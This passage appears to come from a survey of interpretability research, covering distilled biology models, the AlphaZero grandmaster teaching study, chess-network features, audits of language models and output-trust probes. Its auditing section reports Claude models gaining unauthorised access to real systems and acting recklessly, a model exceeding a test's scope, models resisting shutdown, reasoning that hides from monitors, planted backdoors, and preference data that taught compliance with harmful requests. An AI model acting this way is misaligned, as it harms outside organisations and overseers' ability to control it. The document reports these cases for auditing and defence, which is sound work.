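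It is also unclear how much scGPT contributed. As the paper defines them, the first two steps together just compute ten weighted sums of a cell's gene activity. An adaptor trained directly on gene activity with the same developmental tree could in principle learn those sums without scGPT. Even random matrices might do well, because they tend to keep cells with similar gene activity close together. Critics have made the same objection to the tree of life in Evo 2. The paper's baselines include neither random matrices nor an adaptor trained directly on gene activity.

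Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, found that attention patterns in scGPT and Geneformer added nothing to simple facts about individual genes when predicting the effects of altering genes. The simple facts gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.70 for the attention patterns.

### When a distilled model can replace the original

Kendiukhov also compressed the extracted algorithm in stages and counted the measures on which each version did significantly worse than a larger one:

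| Version | Size | Measures with a significant loss (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups of attention heads | 17.5 MB | reference |
| One attention head | 5.9 MB | 0 |
| One head, reduced to 64 components | 0.73 MB | 5 |
| 16 components with 60 input and 60 output genes each | 0.12 MB | 7 |

The first reduction lost almost no accuracy, but the resulting 5.9 MB matrix is still too large for a person to read. A biologist could inspect the smallest version gene by gene, but it was no more accurate than the simple baselines. When Kendiukhov removed the 64 components one at a time, four of them accounted for 66% of the total drop in performance. These four matched recognisable groups of genes, such as those that distinguish B cells from T cells. They were the easiest components to explain, but keeping only them reduced balanced accuracy on the main branches of blood development from 0.820 to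 0.572.

The named properties in MAPS had the same weakness. A readable model loses accuracy whenever it leaves out the many weak signals, or combinations of signals, that the original relies on. It loses little when one or two strong signals account for most of the original's accuracy, as may be true of fragment length in Pleiades.

Deciding whether a distilled model can replace the original requires testing both on the same new cases, in the setting where people will use the model, and with enough cases to rule out a loss that would matter. The Pleiades study does not provide this comparison, because it gives no score for the full classifier on the 25 people. Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* reports an AUROC of 0.82 for the full model in the original preprint, but does not specify which patients that covers. The regression's 0.78 could therefore represent a small loss, a large one or none.

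A replacement also has to do everything people use the original for. Prima Mente applies Pleiades to Parkinson's disease as well, where the distilled classifier did no better than guessing. The company still uses the large model. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports that Pleiades is part of a live clinical study at 15 UK sites, where it is meant to help classify patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease and manage waiting lists.

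## Teaching grandmasters what a chess engine knows

Goodfire and Kendiukhov each turned what they found inside a large model into a smaller program. Researchers can also try to teach their findings to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four of the world's best chess players what they had found inside AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess engine. The journal *PNAS* published a revised version in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

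AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and plays better than any person, so it may have found ideas that players have missed. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had used probes to recover from its activations many chess concepts that players had already named. Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that had no name.

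### Finding a concept

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations and choose the best one. Every search therefore produces a chosen line of play and many inferior lines.

Schut and colleagues assumed that the chosen line is better because it contains more of something, such as well-placed pieces, and that this something corresponds to a direction v in the network's activation space. To find v, they ran the positions from both kinds of line through the network, recorded the activations at one layer, and solved this problem:

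minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for an inferior line. The product v · z measures how much of the concept a position contains. Minimising ‖v‖₁ pushes most entries in v to zero, as the same penalty does in a sparse autoencoder. This matters because one of the layers they used has 16,384 activations, so many directions could separate two lines.

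Suppose, for a small invented case, that a layer has three activations. They are (2, 1, 5) and then (3, 1, 4) along the chosen line, and (1, 1, 5) and then (1, 2, 6) along the inferior one. The vector v = (1, 0, 0) gives 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1, so it satisfies both conditions using a single activation. (A vector of zeros would also satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version has to require a minimum gap or something equivalent.)

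For each concept, the researchers compared the chosen line with several inferior lines that branched off at different points, which ruled out more accidental solutions. They reversed the inequality to find plans that prevent something. They also used only positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker, earlier version chose different moves, so any concept they found was probably one AlphaZero had learned late in training.

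### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers applied two filters.

The teachability filter tests whether a concept helps another network. The researchers first collected prototypes, which are other positions where v satisfies the same inequalities. Their student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

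Students trained on prototypes improved much more than the comparison students, and they also improved more on ordinary positions. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the prototypes being good training material in general, rather than from the concept they shared.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human ones. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each through the network and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied. They then tried to rebuild v from a limited number of directions from each set:

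novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive no matter how many directions they allowed. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A positive score is only weak evidence that an idea is new to people. AlphaZero's network was trained on its own games, and the concept vectors came from its own lines, so both probably favour its games in the comparison. The filter also can't detect an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play.

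### One concept in words

One concept involves quiet moves that prepare something much later. In one puzzle, White wants to bring a bishop into play. The grandmaster moved it straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, where Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The position is the same as if the bishop had gone there directly, except that Black's pawn has moved.

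That pawn would have helped to shelter Black's king, and pawns can't move backwards. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen (9 points on the usual scale) for a bishop and a knight (6 points together). White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a modest queen move and later pushes a pawn away from its own king, which players normally avoid. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as improving one's own pieces while using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes. They acknowledge that this description may be incomplete and that what the examples share is not obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

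The 11 inputs of the Alzheimer's test form a rule that anyone can read and check. Nobody has written this chess concept down as a rule, so the evidence that it exists outside AlphaZero is that people can solve new examples of it after seeing others.

### The test with four grandmasters

The preprint thanks the participants by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home in three phases:

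1. Baseline (two hours). The player chose a move for each puzzle and explained the choice.
2. Teaching (one hour). The player studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred line and the main alternatives from its search.
3. Final test (two hours). The player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers never told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. They assigned different concepts to different players so that the study could cover more concepts.

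Each player saw 36 or 48 puzzles, but these totals cover all three phases, and the teaching phase reused the baseline puzzles. There were four puzzles per concept in each phase. Three concepts therefore gave 12 puzzles per phase and 3 × 12 = 36 in total, and four concepts gave 16 per phase and 3 × 16 = 48 in total. The preprint reported only percentages, but the *PNAS* version gives the counts:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Reported gain (percentage points) | Extra puzzles solved |
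|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 | 1 |

The "15" does not fit the reported gain, since 7 of 15 would be a gain of 9 points, while 7 of 16 would be a gain of 6. Either way, the smallest gain is one puzzle.

Chance could easily produce the smaller gains. A player with a 40% chance of solving each of 16 puzzles would solve six or seven on average, but scores of four or nine would not be unusual. The largest gain is harder to attribute to chance. If the first grandmaster's five successes had fallen at random among the 24 different puzzles, all five would have been in the final test only about 2% of the time.

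Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. The usual formula gives at least 0.32 for any 13 whole-number changes that include eight gains and two losses and add up to 11. A 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, or wider. The players probably improved, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

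### Whether the players learned the concepts

The study had no control group of players, so it could not rule out causes of improvement other than the concepts. After an hour with AlphaZero's answers, a grandmaster would know that the right move in these puzzles is often slow and surprising, and might look for such moves without having learned any particular concept. The *PNAS* version adds a discussion of this possibility, which it calls priming, but argues that players at this level are less susceptible to it because they already search for unobvious ideas. That is plausible, but a control group that studied equally surprising puzzles on other concepts would have tested it. The researchers ran a broadly similar comparison for the student networks but not for the players.

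The scoring also measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than the quality of the move. An answer counted as correct only if the player chose AlphaZero's move and did not give incorrect reasoning for it. This is probably fair in most positions, since AlphaZero is much the stronger player, but the preprint describes some where it is not. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero forced the draw at once, but a grandmaster objected that this was the worst of several drawing moves in practice, because the others carried no risk and gave a human opponent the chance to make a mistake. In another drawn position, several moves were about equally good, and the researchers acknowledge that the puzzle was poor. A separate engine could have measured how much worse each player's move was than the best move, so that an equally good alternative would not be marked wrong.

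Strict scoring could also have missed some learning. Schut and colleagues noticed that players in the final test often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then played a different one.

The preprint discusses one concept that a grandmaster did not seem to learn. It involves accepting fewer pieces or pawns in return for space and better-placed pieces. In the baseline phase, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position where White was a pawn down. In the final test, White was again a pawn down, and AlphaZero advanced a pawn at the edge of the board instead of trying to win one back. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could defend the extra pawn with a rook. AlphaZero's search had found that the rook would be badly placed defending it.

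This failure suggests the grandmaster recognised the idea but still gave more weight to the pawn. Four examples may be too few to change a habit built over thousands of games. The researchers also suggest that some concepts may require more calculation than a person can do, in which case more examples would not help.

The *PNAS* version is more cautious than the preprint, which called the work an "important first milestone". It describes the human results as only a proof of concept and says statistical conclusions would require a larger study. The study did not test whether the players remembered the concepts later or won more games.

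### What the running engine contributed

AlphaZero had to run at every stage of this study. Its search produced the lines that defined each concept and identified the prototypes. The grandmasters then studied its recommended moves, and the researchers used those moves to mark the answers. Because people learned from these moves, which are outputs, the best-known case of teaching people something from inside a model was not study-only use, even if the term is defined loosely enough to allow running an engine in a laboratory.

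This supports the complement position in one respect, because it shows that studying an engine and using it can be parts of the same method. Combining the two also makes it harder to tell what studying the internals added. Chess players have learned from engines' moves for decades, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) examines similar learning among Go players. A grandmaster in the teaching phase did much the same thing as a grandmaster at home with an engine. The difference was that the puzzles were selected and grouped by concept using the engine's activations.

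To measure that contribution, researchers could give some players puzzles grouped by concept vector and others puzzles chosen only because a strong and a weaker version of the engine disagree about the best move. If both groups improved equally, the work on activations added nothing to what the players learned. Schut and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their study is stronger evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero than that reading its internals helped them.

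Some evidence indicates that concept vectors affect AlphaZero's play. When the researchers strengthened vectors for known strategic themes, the network solved more puzzles on those themes. This suggests that the method can find directions the network uses, but the researchers tested themes from a standard set of human puzzles, not the newly discovered concepts.

### What researchers have read from chess models since

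Schut and colleagues could not share AlphaZero's proprietary code or the games they used, so outside researchers mostly work on other models. Many use Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the same design. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of its network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They replaced the network's internal computations with approximations built from sparse features, and traced how those features influence one another as the network computes a move.

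Chess has exact rules, so the researchers could check many labels automatically. One feature was labelled as an opponent's piece that a pawn can capture. That label was correct for 97% of the squares where the feature activated, and the feature activated on 87% of the squares that fitted the label. The labels for tactics matched less well. For a feature labelled as squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate, the figures were 67% and only 10%.

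Lin and colleagues' main example is a position where White can checkmate in one move. The network, running without search, gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They traced the low probability to a feature that detects one of White's pawns, which is next to White's king. When they ablated the feature on that square, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%.

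They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. The ablation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because disabling a pawn detector is much like taking the pawn off the board, and removing the pawn itself gave almost the same result, 91.7%. They also ran a more specific test, suppressing a later feature related to exchanging queens, which raised the probability of checkmate by less than 4 percentage points. The pawn clearly affects the network's choice, but the reason is less certain.

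This is model knowledge, which could help developers find blind spots in Leela's network but teaches a player nothing about chess, since any competent player would see the checkmate. Three players took part in the study, but only to rate how consistent and complex the features were. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) also concerns a fault in Leela's network, in which learned habits override what it computes by looking ahead.

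Other studies differ on how much of a chess network people can recognise. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six strategic themes, such as control of the centre. The probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50–65% accurate in deep ones. Accuracy also fell by roughly 10 percentage points on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become increasingly alien in layers closer to its choice of move.

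The deep layers could contain new concepts, but a failed probe doesn't show that they do. A layer near the output may have dropped information that is no longer needed to choose a move.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in Maia-2, a network that predicts human players' moves at a chosen skill level. They probed for 172 concepts, most of them more concrete than strategic themes, and accuracy was about 96% after each of the network's two main processing blocks. Accuracy was also nearly the same at every skill setting, even in positions where Maia-2 blunders at low settings and finds the best move at high ones. These results may differ from those of Lomasov and colleagues as much because of the concepts chosen as because of the networks.

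Jiao and colleagues then retrained only Maia-2's final layer, using the best moves as targets. At the lowest skill settings, its accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The activations already contained the information needed for most of the good moves, but the original final layer did not use it to choose them. The grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it may have done something similar, though a result about a network is not evidence about people. If so, good teaching would have to show players both the idea and when to trust it.

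Chess also provides evidence that a model can be both strong and readable. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces a network that processes the board as 64 separate squares. The design raised the rating of the chess engine Leela by more than 100 points, at a time when new versions of major engines seldom gain more than 50, and the improved engine won tournaments against Stockfish, the usual champion. These gains in strength gave developers a reason to adopt the design even if they had no interest in studying it. Because each activation belongs to a square, researchers can also see where on the board a feature is active. They found features for familiar tactics, such as attacking two pieces at once, and for some less familiar patterns.

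### Explanations without the internals

A rival approach produces chess concepts in words without reading any activations. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models propose properties of a position, each written as a short program, and kept those that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain why an engine prefers one move to another, their method compares likely continuations after each move and selects the properties that best distinguish them.

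Fifteen titled players compared these explanations with ones that the same language models wrote directly. They preferred the new method in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes an even split. An automatic test gave a clearer result. For all eight language models, properties found by the new method did better on positions that weren't used to choose them.

Many of these properties, such as having more material or keeping both bishops, are familiar to any club player, so Press and Golubev's explanations are readable but may contain little new. They need only an engine's moves and evaluations, which also makes them a natural baseline for future attempts to teach players from activations. The concepts that Schut and colleagues found may be new, but nobody can fully put them into words.

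### Repeating the teaching experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the teaching step. The later studies asked players to rate features, label positions or choose between explanations, and none measured whether anyone played better afterwards.

Schut and colleagues published all the prototypes from their human experiment, so another group could give the same puzzles to more players without needing AlphaZero, and could use Leela to look for new concepts. World champions are scarce, but a larger study could recruit ordinary grandmasters and masters. If players solve about 40% of the puzzles and each takes a final test of 16, the study would need about 24 people in each group to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between players taught with concept vectors and players taught with other surprising puzzles. It would need more if the players' abilities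 varied widely.

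## Auditing language models before release and after incidents

Researchers studied AlphaZero to learn about chess. But companies that sell language models study them mainly to learn about the models themselves, such as whether a model has a goal its developers did not intend, which training examples caused an unwanted behavior, or why it did something harmful.

### Searching for a hidden objective

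In Olah's auditing game, one researcher altered an image network and a colleague had to find the alteration. In 2025, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran similar games with language models. Teams competed to find a secret objective inside a model. The teams that had sparse autoencoders (SAEs) won, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

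SAEs suit this task because, unlike probes, they do not need labelled examples of the objective. Nanda's team found that simple probes are better at detecting harmful prompts, but there the target is known. An auditor with an SAE can run the model on ordinary prompts, pick out active features that the prompts do not explain, and read other texts that activate them. If the texts and features suggest an objective, the auditor can test for it with prompts on which a model with that objective would behave differently from one without it.

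The teams' win does not show how much the SAEs contributed, because teams can also differ in skill and in what else they can examine. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, tools for reading activations gave no advantage, although the task was to predict behaviour, not to find a secret.

A planted objective may also be easier or harder to find than a real one. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to behave in some unusual way so that the behaviour can be studied. How easily interpretability tools could read a planted behaviour depended strongly on how it had been trained in. Generating the training data for one behaviour by a different procedure made that behaviour consistently harder to read, and also changed how the training methods ranked by readability. Success at finding planted objectives is therefore only a rough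 guide to finding real unwanted ones, since nobody designs those.

Auditors of a real model also have no known answer to check their findings against, so if they find nothing, the model may be sound or they may have missed something. Nanda does not expect interpretability, or any other method, to establish that a model is not deceptive, but he thinks that finding deception with medium reliability would still be very helpful.

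Auditors can sometimes narrow their search for hidden behaviours by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which are set off by a particular trigger. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. This is useful to know before publishing a model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can try to recover the knowledge.

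According to the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the developer's account of its tests of the model), the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (cited in Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). OpenAI also found that year that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who reads only what these models write will therefore miss more of their thinking. This is a reason to examine activations, though it does not show that auditors can find the missing reasoning there.

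### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Once auditors have found an unwanted behaviour, the developer needs to know where it came from. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then on preferences. Each preference example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and training makes the model more likely to answer like the chosen response. Dolci, a preference data set that the research institute Ai2 published for its Olmo 3 models, has about 260,000 of these examples.

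Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe how researchers at Goodfire used a model's internals to predict what Dolci would teach. They took Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, after supervised fine-tuning and trained an SAE on its layer 24. They then worked through the preference data as follows:

1. Run every chosen and rejected response through the model, record which features are active, and group features that tend to be active together.
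2. Group the examples by topic, using features from both responses, so that the grouping does not depend on which response was the chosen one.
3. For each example and each group of features, measure how much more often the features appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one.
4. Average this difference within a topic and subtract the average for all the other examples.
5. Repeat the calculation on two halves of the data, and keep only the results that point the same way in both.

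The subtraction in step 4 corrects for the fact that chosen responses may be longer, which would activate more features of every kind. Suppose features for going along with a request favour the chosen response by 0.4 in crime stories and by 0.1 elsewhere. The difference is 0.3, so the researchers would expect training to make the model more compliant when someone presents a harmful request as fiction.

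In a comparison of the model's responses before and after the preference training, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features had changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), probably because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The prompts in this test came from Dolci, so the figures do not show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. Because preference training is meant to make a model resemble the chosen responses, a program that counted refusals, links and bold text might predict many of the same changes without using the model's internals. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that a language model reading the data would have to guess what training will teach, whereas this method measures it. A direct comparison would show how much measuring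 improves the predictions.

The most important finding was that preference training on Dolci improved the models' general abilities but also made them comply with more harmful requests. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire had traced part of this change to individual examples in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. In one example, the prompt asks the model to act as a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and find a drug dealer, and the chosen response complies. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after training, so some of the change was a general decline in refusing.

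The method also found behaviours that nobody would have written a test for. One group of examples taught the model to write enthusiastic fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

To repair the safety problem, Bhalla and colleagues tried removing examples, steering the model during training, and changing the reward. The last of these worked best. If r is the reward for a response and s measures how strongly the response shows the unwanted behaviour, training uses

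r′ = r − λs

where the researchers choose the weight λ. Suppose a model is equally likely to comply or refuse, and the data give complying a reward of 2 and refusing a reward of 1. In the simplest version of the theory, training makes complying e^(2−1), or about 2.7, times as likely as refusing. If s is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, setting λ to 1 makes the rewards equal and leaves the model as it was. Setting λ to 2 makes refusing 2.7 times as likely, so the method can strengthen a safeguard, whereas removing examples can only stop the data from weakening it. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests but not of harmless ones.

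Narrower behaviours were harder to fix. The researchers tried to prevent four of them: praising people for nonsensical physics theories, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which test a question came from, and inventing web links on sensitive topics. Only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount, and they did not return to their earlier level. The fan fiction persisted even after the researchers removed matching preference examples. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised training data, so their first search had found only part of the cause.

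Rosser and Lee got a similar result with supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3. They scored training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to an unwanted behaviour, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model. This worked for refusal but mostly failed for other behaviours. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an earlier study of OLMo 2, removing flagged examples also significantly reduced compliance with harmful requests. The evidence that tracing a behaviour to training data leads to a repair is therefore good for refusal but weak for most other behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that training cannot easily change a behaviour in isolation if few examples show it or if it is closely tied to other behaviours.

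As a further check, the researchers deliberately introduced a fault by rewriting 5% of the training examples so that the responses mentioned goblins. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and the repairs greatly reduced that share. But they had built their goblin detector from examples made for that purpose, so the experiment mainly tested whether they could repair a known fault.

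Goodfire could do this work because Ai2 publishes its training data, its methods and copies of its models from intermediate stages. A company that keeps these private can run the same analysis on its own models, but outsiders can't check the result.

### Explaining an incident

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A partner had built the tests as simulations and told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four such incidents.

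Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth was discovered in August among transcripts that the search had missed. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic did not need activations for this, because when a model contacts an outside system, the address appears in its transcript.

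Establishing why the models had acted as they did was harder. In July, Anthropic relied on their written reasoning to judge whether they believed they were in a simulation. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the September assessment also used reruns of the models from points in the transcripts, tests outside the original tasks, and analysis of the models' activations. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its new diagnosis included recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

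The September assessment combined evidence from the model's internals with two methods that look only at behaviour, so the change in diagnosis does not show what the activations contributed by themselves. Rerunning a transcript shows how often a model makes the same choice, and altering a detail shows whether the choice depends on that detail. Activations might also show whether the model represented a system as real while writing that it was simulated, though a probe alone would not show whether that information affected what the model did.

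The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate case in August. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, this time with internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of the nine transcripts in depth and then the other eight. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team put a lot of work into both assessments because such assessments often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

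Outside investigators may find such evidence hard to check. Anthropic also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the first four incidents. Anthropic's description of the agreement mentions access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Unless METR can also examine activations, it will have to rely on Anthropic's account of them.

Investigators can sometimes explain troubling behaviour without examining a model's internals. When Palisade Research showed models resisting shutdown while working on mathematics problems, Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning. The models were trying to finish the problems, and they stopped resisting when the prompt made allowing the shutdown a higher priority. The team ended its investigation there, without using its interpretability tools. Reading the reasoning is a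 sensible first step in any investigation, but it will explain less if newer models write down less of their reasoning.

### How much of a model researchers can read

In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, argued that neural networks are much easier to read than most researchers believe. The essay attracted wide attention. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire.

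Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread this evidence. He thinks most neurons have one main function, and their seemingly unrelated functions develop from it. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" aren't adjacent.

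Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls his view a working hypothesis and notes that the new figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. If he is right, auditors could read a model's neurons directly, without an SAE, whose features change from one training run to the next.

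In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided more technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using another Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%.

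This shows that most of the weak activations matter little on average, but it doesn't show that anyone can understand the strong ones. The average could also hide serious damage in rare cases. A 2.9% rise could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or an error nearly four times as large on 1% of the text and no change on the rest. Auditors worry most about rare cases because a hidden objective may affect only a few responses.

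Tigges and colleagues tested understanding separately. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and a language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy, since a neuron for Colorado is simpler to tell apart from one for cookery than from one for Utah. In another test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired up to 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, but only where the neuron had been strongly active.

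testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. Safety researchers most need explanations that work in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposes testing them on malicious prompts, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also points out that the leading companies' models may have designs that nobody outside has seen.

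Size is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to limit the rise in their loss to 2.9%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even with a perfect one-line description of every neuron, a full account of how the largest model processes one token would run to about 286,000 lines. An auditor with a narrower question may need to examine far fewer neurons, since earlier work by the research group Transluce found small groups of neurons that account for particular behaviours.

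In the same post, inneratom-ai questions the 92% figure because Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

Other evidence supports Cammarata's view of individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. However, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so knowing what each neuron does only partly explains how the model recalls the fact.

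Several prominent researchers were unconvinced by the essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Christopher Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands under 0.01% of how the leading models work. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly.

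Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons in an open model that have a recognisable main job, while Hilton's 0.01% is the share of a leading model's workings that anyone can explain, so the two figures are compatible. The gap between them depends on how much of a model's behaviour comes from combinations of neurons, which Cammarata acknowledges is an open question. Better descriptions of neurons would help auditors form suspicions about a model, but would not justify clearing it.

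While the dispute continues, the companies' own teams have turned to more practical work. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in writing, to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, and to study how models think and how training carries over to new situations. Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move from full reverse-engineering to practical problems a year earlier. Much of this work exists because the models are in use. Unlike a team's search for a hidden objective, catching misbehaviour during deployment requires tools that are fast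 enough, and use little enough computing power, to run while the model works.

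## Using internal signals to decide when to trust an output

Internal signals can help someone decide whether to trust a single output, whereas an audit assesses the model as a whole. While the model works, a probe reads its activations and estimates the probability p that the output is wrong or dishonest. A rule then accepts the output or defers it to a person or another check. Because the model has already computed the activations, a simple probe adds very little computation.

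### When to defer

Suppose that acting on a wrong output loses L and that reviewing an output costs c. Accepting an output loses pL on average. Deferring it costs c, provided that the reviewer catches every error and leaves good outputs alone. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

If an error costs $500 and a review costs $10, the threshold is 2%.

Reviewers miss some errors. If they catch only a share r of them, the expected loss from deferring is c + (1 − r)pL and the threshold becomes c/(rL), which is 4% when r is one half. The rule also needs accurate probabilities, so about 3% of the outputs that receive a p of 3% should be wrong. AUROC does not test this, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the outputs.

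As an invented example, take 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong, and a probe that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
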